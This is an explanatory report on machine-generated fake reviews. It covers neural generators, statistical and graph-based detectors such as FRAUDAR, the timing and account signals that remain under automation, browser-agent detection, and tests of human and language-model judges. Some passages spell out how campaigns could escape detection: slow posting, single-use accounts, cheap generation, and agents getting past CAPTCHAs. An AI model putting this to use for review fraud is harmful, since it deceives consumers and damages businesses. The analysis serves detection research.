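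A fake review has to influence readers as well as go unnoticed to be useful to its buyer. In a second round, with 400 surveys on 80 restaurants, Yao and colleagues asked readers to rate, from 1 to 5, the usefulness of each review they believed was real. The generated reviews averaged 3.15, almost as high as the real ones at 3.28. This average leaves out the generated reviews that readers recognized as fake, which were probably the worst, so it overestimates the overall quality of the output.

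### Detecting a generator by its own statistics

Yao and colleagues then looked for a defence. They reasoned that a network of fixed size cannot store all the information in 304 million characters of text. It learns the patterns most useful for prediction and loses some finer ones, so the character patterns in its output should differ slightly from those in human writing, even when the average word length and the share of verbs look right.

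Their detector trains two new networks of the same general kind. One, F, learns from reviews that the platform knows an attacker's program generated. The other, L, learns from real reviews. To classify a review of N characters, the detector asks both networks for the probability of each character that actually comes next and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

Λ = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ log [P_F(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) / P_L(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

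where the sum runs from t = 1 to N − 1. If Λ is above zero, the review is more typical of the generator than of human writers, and the detector classifies it as generated.

The method can use differences that no reader would notice. Suppose F gives each actual character a probability of 42% on average and L gives it 40%. A single character is then almost no evidence. But if the ratio of 1.05 held for every character of a 400-character review, the review would be about 300 million times more likely under F than under L. In real text, the ratio jumps above and below 1 from one character to the next, but over a long review the jumps tend to cancel out while a consistent difference remains.

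Trained on 120,000 generated and 120,000 real reviews, the new detector reached an F-score of 0.98 on text generated at a temperature of 1.0. The 77-feature detector, retrained on the same reviews, reached only 0.55. With 1,000 reviews of each kind, the new detector still reached 0.80. It also worked when the attacker lowered the temperature after training, because the more varied text it had trained on contains common patterns as well as rare ones. It was much less reliable when the attacker raised the temperature.

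These tests used equal numbers of real and generated reviews, so precision would be lower on a live site. If 12% of reviews there were generated, precision would be about 35% for the detector that scored 0.80 and 87% for the one that scored 0.98, assuming that precision and recall were equal in the tests. The detector trained on ample data might therefore have been usable, but the one trained on 1,000 examples would have needed other evidence to support its results.

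A more basic difficulty is that the defence assumes the platform already has correctly labelled reviews from the attacker's own model. Yao and colleagues argue that 1,000 such reviews is a modest number, given that researchers had collected about 250,000 fake Yelp reviews. But those were reviews that Yelp had filtered, presumably written by people, and a network could not learn from them what a particular generator's text looks like. A platform would first have to catch a thousand generated reviews some other way, perhaps through the accounts that posted them.

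Longer reviews give the detector more characters to average over, so Yao and colleagues suggested that platforms set a minimum length. Requiring 300 characters raised the F-score from 0.80 to 0.86. The average review in their training data had 483 characters. Ana's sixty-word review of the Copper Pot would probably just meet the 300-character minimum. A site that adopted the rule would lose shorter honest reviews, and the experiment did not measure that loss.

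### The cost argument and what happened to it

An attacker could respond by training a larger network, which would lose less information and produce text closer to human writing but would need more training text and time. Yao and colleagues found that doubling the network from 128 to 256 units, the small components that hold its memory, lowered the detector's F-score by 3.95% and increased training time by 72%. Doubling it from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered the F-score by only 2.70% and increased training time by 435%. They concluded that escaping detection this way would be too expensive for all but the best-resourced attackers, especially since a minimum review length could cancel the benefit of doubling from 512 to 1,024 units.

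This interpretation of their measurements was reasonable, but it depended on attackers keeping the same design and paying for the training themselves. Ben Zhao, one of the researchers, did not expect the advantage to last. He told Scientific American, in *Could AI Be the Future of Fake News and Product Reviews?*, that searching for such flaws was "just a short-term fix" because better hardware and more data would allow future models to capture the missing patterns.

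The assumption about design proved wrong within a year. Juuti and colleagues adapted machine translation software to "translate" a restaurant's name, location, type of food and star rating into a review. Training took one night on an ordinary desktop computer, by their estimate about a tenth of the time the Chicago network had needed, and used about $1.30 of electricity. The reviews stayed on topic better than the older system's, even though the new system cost the attacker less. A detector they had trained on reviews from the rebuilt Chicago system failed to recognise the new ones. This detector was simpler than the one with two networks, but its failure suggests that a platform would need fresh examples each time attackers changed models.

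Soon attackers didn't need to train a model from scratch either. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) started with GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI had already trained on 40 gigabytes of web text and released to the public. They trained it further on reviews and used a second public model to discard any output with the wrong sentiment. The further training took five days for the Yelp reviews, longer than the Chicago group's 72 hours. But OpenAI had already done the expensive part of the training, and Adelani and colleagues argued that an attacker with little expertise could do the rest.

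The costs have continued to fall. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely downloadable models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on standard language model tests has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. A general-purpose model can now write a restaurant review on request, without extra training on reviews. The model's size still affects the quality of the text, but the person who wants fake reviews does not pay to train the model.

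The two-network detector might still work on modern text. A platform with enough examples from a newer model could look for statistical differences, as the detectors covered in a later section do. But the platform can no longer count on the cost of training to keep fraudsters from using better generators.

### Accounts and timing

Yao and colleagues also claim in their abstract that automated attacks can "eliminate the signature burstiness" that makes human campaigns easy to detect. Paid workers tend to post in bursts, but a script can release reviews at whatever rate its owner chooses.

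The researchers did not test whether generated reviews could evade detectors based on reviewer activity. Their description of the attack explicitly excludes manipulating metadata, such as the reviewer's reputation, review history, posting date and network address. The generated reviews had a restaurant and a rating but no accounts or dates, and no detector in the study used timing. The researchers did not need to post anything on Yelp to get their results. For future work, they suggest using deep learning to control the general behaviour of accounts to evade detectors that use metadata.

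The claim about bursts is plausible, since it is easy to make a program wait between reviews. But avoiding a burst removes only one of the signals from the previous section. If forty reviews are spread over a year but each comes from a new account that gives one five-star rating and then becomes inactive, the slow schedule may not help much. Finding out whether software can also make the accounts look normal requires an experiment that includes accounts.

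Yelp made a similar point when journalists asked about the study. *Why AI could be your business's toughest customer* (2017), a World Economic Forum reprint of a Business Insider article, quotes Yelp's statement that the researchers had considered only text, while its own software used "many signals beyond text-content alone". Yelp had an obvious interest in sounding well defended, and it gave no evidence that those signals would catch a campaign of generated reviews, but it described the study accurately. In the same article, Zhao pointed out that Amazon can at least check whether a reviewer has bought the product, which better writing does not defeat either.

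Some of the coverage claimed more than the experiments had shown. The researchers had tested the generated reviews against their own detector, trained on Yelp's published decisions without Yelp's private data, but Scientific American reported that Yelp's own filtering software had difficulty detecting them. The magazine also quoted Zhao as saying that the group had "validated the danger" of someone using AI to create fake accounts that could fool current countermeasures, although the study had created only reviews. Zhao added that the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone was yet using AI to manipulate review sites.

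The following year, Juuti and colleagues took a version of the untested claim as a premise. They assumed that an attacker could easily open many accounts, and that account-based detection and limits on posting rates would therefore be ineffective. This let them concentrate on the text, the subject of their study, but they did not test the assumption either.

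## Which behavioural traces automation removes and which it leaves

Shehnepoor and colleagues claim without qualification that bot-generated reviews "leave no behavioral trace". They argue that bots can manipulate the clues detectors use, such as the date, the rating and the number of reviews in a burst, but they offer no measurement to support this. They make a similar statement, that bots hide their footprints, and cite Yao and colleagues, whose experiment left out metadata.

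Software can choose when a review appears and how many stars it gives. But to change what customers see, a campaign needs a certain number of reviews, with certain ratings, from some set of accounts, so the reviews can look unusual in total even when each one looks ordinary. Other metadata, such as purchases and network addresses, record things that the organiser has to obtain rather than simply choose.

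### Signals from human labour and signals from posting

Some of the signals that worked for detecting fraud on Amazon and Yelp came from the way paid reviewers work, while others come from posting reviews, no matter who posts them. A language model replaces only the person who writes the reviews. Adding scheduling software also replaces the person who decides when to post them.

| Signal | Cause | With generated text alone | With generated text and scheduling |
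|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of reviews on a product | Workers finish a job quickly | Remains | Disappears if the organiser can wait |
| Many reviews by one account in a day | Workers earn a fee per review | Remains | Disappears |
| Copied text | Workers save effort | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Same reviewers on unrelated products | Sellers hire from one pool | Remains | Remains if the organiser reuses accounts |
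| New or briefly active accounts | Every review needs an account | Remains | Weakens if accounts stay active for longer |
| Shared network addresses | Every post needs a connection | Remains | Remains |
| Shared or unusual devices | Every post comes from some machine | Remains | Remains |
| Missing or refunded purchases | The reviewer was not a real customer | Remains | Remains |
| Shifted average rating | The client is paying for it | Remains | Remains, but builds up slowly |

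Saying that a trace "remains" means only that its cause still exists. A detector may lack the data to find the trace, and an organiser may be able to pay to make it fainter.

Copied text is the only signal in the table that text generation removes by itself. Generating a new review for every account takes little more effort than pasting an old one. But posting forty generated reviews of the Copper Pot in one afternoon creates as large a burst as posting forty written by people.

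The overlap among reviewers is harder to classify. The Amazon sellers on Facebook shared reviewers because they recruited from the same groups of people. Someone who sells machine-generated reviews to many businesses has no such groups, but controls a stock of accounts, and using each one for several clients saves money. The overlap disappears only if the review seller can afford to use each account once or very few times.

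Network addresses are useful but easy to overrate. Shehnepoor and colleagues describe research on Twitter that treated accounts as suspect when they posted from the same address under different names. However, families, offices and mobile networks also share addresses. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that blocking addresses with a bad history is not enough by itself, because bots rotate addresses easily.

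Better writing does not reduce the cost of meeting a purchase requirement. If a site accepts reviews only from buyers, sixty fake reviews of a $20 product require $1,200 of orders. A seller who commissions reviews of its own product gets most of that money back, but still pays the site's commission and perhaps the postage, while a competitor planting bad reviews gets nothing back.

Spammers can make a detector less effective by adapting to it. In simulations, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026, *TH-GNN*) found that a detector based on rating statistics did worse when fake profiles imitated ordinary users.

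### A fast campaign and a slow one

Take a product that normally gets two reviews a day. If customers post independently and at a steady average rate, the number of reviews in any period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The distance of a count from normal, in standard deviations, is then

z = (observed − expected) / √expected

An organiser who posts sixty fakes in three days raises the count from 2 to 22 a day. That gives z = (22 − 2) / √2, or about 14, which chance variation in honest reviews would not produce. If the organiser posts one fake a day for sixty days, the count rises to only 3 a day and z = (3 − 2) / √2, or about 0.7. Nearly a third of days would have three or more reviews even without the fakes, so a detector that checks one day at a time would find nothing unusual.

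Over the whole sixty days, though, the product should have received 120 reviews and received 180. That gives z = (180 − 120) / √120, or about 5.5. For a steady excess of k reviews a day over a normal rate of λ, the distance after T days is

z = k × √(T / λ)

so the evidence grows with the square root of time. In this example it passes three standard deviations after 18 days. Scheduling has removed the burst but not the additional reviews.

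The total can show that the product no longer gets two reviews a day, but not why. If a discount or a new season raises sales by half, honest customers will also post three reviews a day, and the total after sixty days will again be 180. On a site with a million products, if 1% of them grow that much, 10,000 honest products will show the same rise as the slow campaign. Real review counts also vary more than the Poisson model allows, since customers buy and post more on some days than on others. If the true variance were three times as large, the excess would shrink from 5.5 standard deviations to 3.2. If a slow campaign starts on the day a product is launched, there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

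A platform that knows a product's sales figures can check whether a rise in reviews comes from a rise in sales. If 100 people buy the product each day and two of them review it, a rise in sales to 150 explains a third daily review. If sales stay at 100, the third review means that the share of buyers who leave a review has risen from 2% to 3%, which sales can't explain. Outside researchers rarely have these figures.

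Posting fake reviews slowly also delays the benefit to the seller. Suppose a product starts with 100 reviews averaging 3.9 stars, and new honest reviews average the same. Posting sixty five-star fakes in three days raises the average to 4.30 by the end of the third day. At one fake a day, the average is only 3.93 after three days and 4.07 after a month. Both campaigns reach 4.14 by day sixty, but the fast one gives the seller a better rating for almost the whole two months. The delay matters most to sellers who want good ratings at launch.

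Slow campaigns do the most damage to detectors that start by looking for bursts of reviews. Shehnepoor and colleagues describe one, tested on Amazon reviews, that looks for sudden increases in a product's reviews and then searches within them for groups of fraudsters. Without a sudden increase, the detector never searches for groups, even if the same accounts have reviewed twenty other products together.

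### Accounts with only one review

An organiser can also post each fake review from a new account and never use that account again. Most of the signals from the 2013 Amazon study are then of little use. The account's busiest day has one review, there is no second review to compare for copied text, and the share of extreme ratings can only be 0% or 100%. The account's first and last reviews are the same, so its brevity score is 1, the most suspicious value, but every honest newcomer gets that score too. Only the signals that compare the review with others of the same product, such as how far its rating deviates and how early it appeared, still work normally.

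Treating all accounts with only one review as suspect would not be practical because there are so many of them. In an Amazon data set that Shehnepoor and colleagues list, 42,655 users wrote 53,777 reviews, so at least 73.9% of the users had only one review in the data.

Researchers have often avoided the problem of single-review accounts by excluding them. The 2013 Amazon study required three reviews per account, and Swarup and colleagues kept only users and products with at least five interactions. A good result on such data is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a campaign of single-review accounts.

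Earlier research looked for several single-review accounts run by one person. One method that Shehnepoor and colleagues describe compared the wording and topics of reviews across accounts and reached a precision of up to 80% on Yelp data. It relied on people repeating themselves, which a language model can avoid. A platform can still check the sign-up time, the network address, the device and what the visitor did on the site before posting.

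### Finding groups with FRAUDAR

When one account provides too little evidence, a group may provide enough. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, search for a set of accounts and products with unusually many reviews between them. Their algorithm gives each set S a density score

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

where |S| is the number of accounts and products in the set and f(S) is its total suspiciousness:

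f(S) = Σ aᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is any suspicion already assigned to account or product i, and cᵢⱼ is the weight of the review linking account i to product j, counted only when both are in the set. In the simplest version, every a is 0 and every c is 1, so the score is the number of reviews inside the set divided by the number of accounts and products in it.

When two groups have posted the same share of their possible reviews, the larger group gets a higher FRAUDAR score. Dividing by the number of possible reviews instead would give a perfect score to a single account with a single review, since it has reviewed 100% of a set of one product.

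There are far too many possible sets to check, so the algorithm starts with every account and product on the site, removes the one that contributes least to f, recalculates, and repeats until nothing is left. It then returns the set that had the highest score along the way. For example, if three accounts have each reviewed the same three products, the score is 9 / 6 = 1.5. A fourth account that has reviewed only one of the products lowers it to 10 / 7, or 1.43. The algorithm removes that account first, and the score goes back up to 1.5.

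This shortcut always finds a set with at least half the highest possible score. In the simplest version, the proof is as follows. Let g* be the score of the best set. Every member of that set must have at least g* reviews linking it to other members, because removing a member with fewer would raise the score. When the algorithm is about to remove the first member of the best set, the whole set is still present, so this member has at least g* reviews among everything that remains. The algorithm always removes whatever has the fewest reviews, so everything else that remains has at least g* too. Adding up these numbers counts each review twice, once for its account and once for its product, so the score at that moment is at least g* / 2. The algorithm returns a set at least as good.

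FRAUDAR also has a guarantee against camouflage, in which fraudulent accounts review honest products to look normal. Suppose 100 accounts have each reviewed the same ten client products, and each then reviews fifty popular products. Client products now make up only 17% of each account's reviews, so a detector that relies on that share has a much weaker signal. But the set of 100 accounts and ten products still contains 1,000 reviews, and its FRAUDAR score hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to accounts stolen from honest users, whose real reviews serve as camouflage.

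In practice Hooi and colleagues give reviews of popular products less weight, because very popular products are not suspicious in themselves. The weight is

c = 1 / log(d + 5)

where d is the number of reviews the product has. The guarantee survives because the weight depends only on the product. If it depended on the number of reviews an account had written, a fraudster could dilute every fake by posting more honest-looking reviews.

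The method was tested by adding 200 fake accounts, and 200 products for them to promote, to a sample of Amazon reviews. Once each fake account reviewed about eight of those products, the F-score for finding the fake accounts was above 0.95, with or without camouflage and also with stolen accounts. A competing method reached 0.9 only with more fake reviews and no camouflage. On a network of 41.7 million Twitter users, the algorithm found a dense block of about 4,000 followers and 4,300 accounts they followed. People who checked samples without knowing which accounts the algorithm had picked found that 57% of the sampled followers were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen other users.

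The camouflage guarantee covers only the fraudulent group's own score, so a denser honest group can score higher and hide it. Hooi and colleagues calculated how much fraud could go undetected in a set of real TripAdvisor reviews, assuming that at least half of each client's reviews were fake. Fifty fake accounts with 100 clients could escape only if they posted fewer than 2% of the possible reviews, or fewer than two per account on average.

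That is a strict limit on reusing accounts, but it leaves single-review accounts alone. Consider 1,000 fake reviews of ten products:

| Accounts | Reviews per account | Unweighted density |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 / 110 = 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 / 1,010 = 0.99 |

If every account has only one review, the score stays below 1, however large the campaign. An honest product with 5,000 one-time reviewers scores 5,000 / 5,001, slightly higher than the fraudulent group. Reducing the weight of popular products doesn't solve the problem, because an honest product with just ten one-time reviewers would then score higher than the group.

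So the organiser can escape FRAUDAR by using ten times as many accounts. Language models have lowered the cost of writing the thousand reviews, but not of setting up the thousand accounts, each of which needs a sign-up, a plausible address and device, and perhaps a purchase. Hooi and colleagues note that their method could also use network addresses and review text, so accounts that share only a network address might still form a group. How well this would work depends on how much the organiser spends on keeping the accounts separate.

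### Telling browser agents from people

Even if an account has posted only one review, the site can record how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse during that visit. In 2026 several research groups tested whether such records can be used to detect AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to interpret web pages and choose each action, and other software to click and type.

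*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students on a purpose-built website. Both groups booked flights, shopped, and wrote a forum reply, the task most like posting a review. A classifier that had to tell the agents apart from each other and from people reached an F-score of 0.999 using typing, scrolling and mouse data. It reached 0.82 using only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the button without crossing the page. Agents that pressed keys did so less than a hundredth of a second apart, and several pasted or filled in whole texts at once. People were slower and much less regular.

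The classifier's F-score with behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on kinds of task that were not in its training data, but adding the browser details brought it back above 0.93. The classifier had eight possible answers, so some of the errors were probably confusions between agents, and the scores don't measure how often an agent passed for a person.

A smaller study did separate the two kinds of error. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, recorded twelve people, several simple scripts and three agents on a test shopping site. All four classifiers correctly labelled all 24 visits by four people they had not been trained on, and labelled no script or agent as a person, but this is a small test. The typical gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for scripts, presumably because the agents had to wait for the language model. Xu and Li consider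 this timing unreliable because it is easy to change.

Older detectors that classify sessions only as human or bot can mistake many AI agents for humans. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four such detectors classified between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. Adding "agent" as a third category and training on examples of it eliminated the error. Replaying recorded human mouse movements did not help the agents evade detection, because the software controlling the browser still failed to produce some of the signals that a physical mouse does. The detectors therefore recognised the automation software, not how a language model reasons. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, while the agents filled in forms and browsed, so part of the difference may come from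 the tasks.

These traces also vary between agents. *FP-Agent* found no continuous mouse movement in any of the seven agents it examined, but *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded mouse movement by agents that work from screenshots, and describes one agent's behaviour as human-like. Fayolle and colleagues examined network and browser data from six agents instead of their behaviour. Some of the agents got past every anti-bot measure on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs, yet the researchers could distinguish all six from people. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise. The comparison data for people came from the researchers' own machines, which are a narrow sample of what real customers use.

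Most of these agents were ordinary products that did little to pass for people. Wang and colleagues warn that typing, scrolling and mouse signals may weaken as agents get better at imitating people. Some programs already generate artificial typing and mouse movement, and *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) tests such programs against detectors trained to tell their output from recordings of people.

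None of these experiments involved fake reviews on a live platform. Detecting an agent there would not prove fraud, since Ana could ask one to post her honest review of the Copper Pot. Detecting agents would also miss a paid worker who pastes in machine-generated reviews by hand. Such a worker costs money but can post many more reviews in an hour than someone who has to write them.

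## What newer language models write, and whether readers can tell

The Chicago network of 2017 generated reviews without any information about the restaurant being reviewed, so a second program had to swap in nouns that suited the restaurant. Later systems generated reviews from information about the restaurant or product. They also required less and less work from their users, until anyone with access to a general-purpose model could turn a product page into a plausible customer review.

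### From translation software to general-purpose models

The translation software that Juuti and colleagues adapted normally learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Theirs learned from 2.9 million pairs built from Yelp data. The first half of each pair was a line of facts about the restaurant, and the second half was a real review of it. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the line of facts into a list of numbers. Another part, the decoder, uses those numbers to write the review word by word, estimating

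P(next word | words so far, facts about the restaurant)

Hovy's 2016 generator also chose words to suit a profile, but it had to learn each combination of gender, age and business category separately. A neural network learns from all the reviews at once, so it can combine patterns from gastropub reviews with patterns from reviews of places in Las Vegas.

Always choosing the most probable word made the reviews dull, and 43% of the generated sentences began with "Great food". To add variety, Juuti and colleagues lowered the probability of a random set of words in each review and penalised words already used in it. They could also add spelling mistakes, because the software made almost none. One generated review described a gastropub in Las Vegas as a little pricey but "worth it for the quality of the beer".

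Adelani and colleagues gave GPT-2 a whole real review to start from instead of a line of facts. The model wrote similar reviews, which then went through the sentiment filter. They used 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 Yelp reviews as seeds and generated twenty new reviews per seed. About 67% kept the seed's sentiment, so the filter would leave an average of 13 usable reviews per seed.

The variants kept the sentiment of the seed review better than its facts. One seed was a complaint about a shirt with a hole hidden in its rolled-up sleeves and a shop that refused to take it back. GPT-2 turned this into a complaint about a rude manager that mentioned a blouse, and another network in the same study turned it into a complaint about a restaurant visit. The GPT-2 version might still hurt a clothes shop, but the method was no use to someone who needed a review to fit a particular product.

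General-purpose models need neither the extra training nor the filter. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT's o1 model a table listing the title, features, description and price of home and kitchen products, and asked for one review of each to use in an experiment described below. They had first studied 1,000 real Amazon reviews, and they instructed the model to vary its length and tone in similar ways. In early trials, its reviews showed some habits of real reviewers without any instruction, such as matching the sentiment to the star rating. The model also assigned each review a number of "helpful" votes, which on a live site would have to come from other accounts.

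Language used to be another obstacle. The translation method required a large collection of reviews in the target language and someone who knew its grammar well enough to adapt the rules that kept the text coherent. Current models are multilingual, so the organiser of a campaign doesn't need to speak the customers' language.

Generated reviews may still differ from real ones on average. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, summarise research that found generated reviews more readable and coherent but less specific and less emotional. They caution that these differences may not last as models improve.

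### Adding knowledge about the product

If generated reviews have few specifics, supplying more information might make them harder to detect. Liu and Poesio (2025) tried this with book reviews in *Exploring the Usage of Knowledge Graphs*. A knowledge graph is a database of things and the links between them, and theirs linked keywords to books and books to their reviews. To generate a review, their software looked up a set of keywords and passed the results to a small version of Llama 3.1 that anyone can download. One version of the software added the results to the model's instructions as text, and the other merged them into the numbers at the model's input layer.

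The researchers then ran an existing detector that combines two language models and several statistical measures by majority vote. The knowledge graph did not make the generated reviews harder to detect. The detector separated them from human-written reviews with 88.5% accuracy without the graph, 88.8% when the generating model received the extra knowledge as text, and 89.8% when the knowledge went into its input layer.

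The small increase is harder to interpret because the paper describes the experiment in two different ways. In the abstract, Liu and Poesio write that they used the generated reviews to train the detector, so the higher accuracy would mean that these reviews were better training material. But where they describe the set-up, they write that they trained the detector only on the original reviews and machine-written paraphrases of them, and used the generated reviews only in the test. In that case, the higher accuracy would mean that the extra knowledge made the generated reviews slightly easier to recognise. The smaller of the two increases could also be due to chance (p = 0.054).

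The experiment was also a fairly indirect test of product knowledge. The software retrieved summaries of existing reviews, sometimes of different books that shared a keyword, so it gave the model other people's opinions more than facts about the book. Meng and colleagues supplied product descriptions, which are closer to what a seller would have.

### The price of a thousand reviews

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The cost of a job is

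cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

At November 2026 prices, generating a thousand sixty-word reviews with GPT-6.2 Sol, a capable mid-priced model from OpenAI, would cost about $1.40. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page from a price-tracking site, lists the price that month as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This estimate assumes that a token averages three quarters of an English word, so each review takes 80 output tokens, and that the product description and instructions take 300 input tokens per review. The thousand reviews then need 300,000 input tokens, which cost $0.60, and 80,000 output tokens, which cost $0.80.

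The same calculation works for other models. The older prices below come from a list that Lerman and colleagues compiled, and the prices for GPT-6 Luna and Astra come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

| Model | Date of price | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | $2 / $2 | $0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 / $30 | $5.40 |
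| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 / $50 | $7.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 / $10 | $1.40 |

These estimates are low for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning also counts as output. If GPT-6.2 Sol produced 500 tokens of reasoning for each review, the total would rise to $6.40.

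Yao and colleagues reported in 2017 that human-written fake Yelp reviews cost $1 to $10 each, so a thousand would cost $1,000 to $10,000. Even with the reasoning included, the model costs less than 1% of the lowest human price. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's cost advantage, because a paid worker in a crowdturfing campaign usually also posts the review from an existing account.

Review text was already very cheap to generate in March 2023. Since then, the main change has been in the quality of the review a tenth of a cent buys. Further price cuts would save a fraudster almost nothing. GPT-6.2 Sol would write the previous section's sixty fake reviews of a $20 product for about eight cents, while the orders would cost $1,200.

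### Tests on readers

The share of generated reviews that readers catch means little without the share of real reviews that they wrongly mark. Several experiments provide both figures, or enough detail to calculate them:

| Generator | Readers | Generated reviews marked fake | Real reviews marked fake |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chicago network | Online workers | 16% | 3% |
| Chicago network, rebuilt | Trained readers | 61% | 6% |
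| Translation model, best version | Online workers | 40% | 37% |
| Translation model, best version | Trained readers | 20% | 12% |
| ChatGPT o1 | UK adults | 36% | 34% |

Readers marked the Chicago network's reviews as fake about five times as often as they did real reviews. Most of that difference disappeared with the two newer generators.

The online workers in the third row were 20 native English speakers, who each judged 100 reviews and knew that about half were generated. Juuti and colleagues tested six versions of their system. Across all six, the workers marked 50% of the generated reviews and 37% of the real ones as fake, so they could detect the less convincing versions to some extent. HIIT's *You can’t tell whether an online restaurant review is fake*, a research institute's summary of the study for the public, reports that readers took up to 60% of the fakes for real. That is correct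 for the most convincing version, but the workers accepted only 63% of the real reviews.

The same 20 trained readers who found 61% of the rebuilt Chicago system's reviews found only 20% of the translation model's. With so few readers, that is not significantly better than guessing. A detector trained on the model's output recognised it with an F-score of 0.97, so the reviews did contain clues, but the readers could not use them.

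Adelani and colleagues showed 80 volunteers one real review and three generated ones, all cut to the first three sentences, and asked which was most likely to be real. When the generated reviews came from the version of GPT-2 with extra training on reviews, the volunteers chose correctly 26% of the time for Amazon and 28% for Yelp, compared with 25% for guessing. On a five-point fluency scale, they rated the generated Amazon reviews slightly above the real ones (3.23 against 2.95) and the generated Yelp reviews slightly below (3.30 against 3.49).

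### The British experiment

Meng and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United Kingdom, chosen to match the national population by age, sex and ethnicity, and used the answers of 288. Each participant read the same 50 short reviews in random order, 25 by Amazon customers and 25 by o1, alongside information about the product. Participants imagined working in quality assurance at Amazon, marked each review as human-written or AI-generated, and rated their confidence. They were right 50.8% of the time. They correctly identified 65.8% of the real reviews and 35.8% of the generated ones, which means they marked about a third of each kind as AI-generated.

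The participants probably didn't include a few experts among many people who were guessing, because their scores varied only slightly more than chance would produce. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 8 percentage points, compared with about 7 for pure guessing on 50 reviews. Younger people did slightly better, although age explained only about 2% of the variation. Education, familiarity with language models and time spent on a review made no measurable difference. Practice helped a little, with accuracy rising over the first 35 reviews and then levelling off at around 51.5%. Confidence averaged 67 and was unrelated to accuracy.

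Readers' guesses showed a consistent bias against positive reviews, which Meng and colleagues call a "scepticism bias". The higher a review's star rating, the more likely readers were to think it was fake, whether or not it was. The correlation between the rating and the share of readers who answered correctly was −0.72 for real reviews and +0.75 for generated ones. Readers therefore mistook many real positive reviews for fakes and many generated negative reviews for real ones.

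Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025), in *Genuine or Fake?*, also found that readers struggle to tell generated reviews from real ones. Their 151 consumers made 906 judgments of restaurant reviews and were right 53.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did especially badly on negative generated reviews, which a business might use to damage a competitor.

Distrusting positive reviews makes some sense on a real site. Meng and colleagues cite a British government study estimating that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is fake, and that most of these are positive. In their own experiment, this rule misled readers because the real reviews averaged 4.4 stars and the generated ones 3.9. If most of the fakes had been five-star reviews, as in a typical paid campaign, the same readers would probably have caught more of them, though not by recognising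 machine writing.

The study also used far fewer reviews than participants. The 288 participants made 14,400 judgments, enough to measure precisely how hard these 50 reviews were to judge, but all 25 generated reviews came from one model, one set of instructions and one product category. Another 25 might have been easier or harder. Meng and colleagues found no significant differences between the real and generated reviews in features such as length, even though the generated ones averaged 66 words and the real ones 36. With only 25 reviews of each kind, such a test may detect only large differences.

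Participants also saw nothing about the account behind each review. On a live site, a customer who doubts a review can often open the reviewer's profile and see, for example, that the account praised nine products in one day.

### Language models as judges

Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models that were among the highest-ranked in March 2025. Each model received the product information without the pictures and classified every review three times. The last row shows the human results.

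| Judge | Real reviews recognised | Generated reviews recognised |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% |
| 288 UK adults | 66% | 36% |

On average, the models recognised about 9% of the generated reviews. The o1 model, which had written all of them, classified them correctly in one of 75 attempts. The models' stated confidence averaged 86%, well above that of the human readers.

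Meng and colleagues use the term "veracity bias" for the models' tendency to label almost everything real. They suggest that it arises because people wrote most of the models' training text, which makes "real" the safest answer when the evidence is unclear. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Length also misled the models, which tended to label long, detailed reviews as real even though o1 can produce as much detail as anyone asks for. Their accuracy rose with length for real reviews (a correlation of 0.85) and fell with length for generated ones (−0.47).

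DeepSeek-R1 is the exception to the veracity bias. It labelled 69% of the generated reviews as real but only 39% of the real ones. Reversing all its answers would have given an accuracy of about 65%, better than any other judge in the table. With so few reviews, this may be due to chance. If it isn't, the two sets of reviews differed in some recognisable way, but the model tended to assign the wrong label to each set.

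The test is weak evidence of how well a language model could do this job in late 2026, because newer versions have replaced the models in the table. A current model might be a better judge, but the fakes would also come from current models, and the 2025 results don't show which improvement would matter more. All seven models also worked from one plain request, with no examples of either kind of review. The large difference between untrained readers and the trained detector in the 2018 study suggests that examples matter a great deal.

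### Who does better than chance

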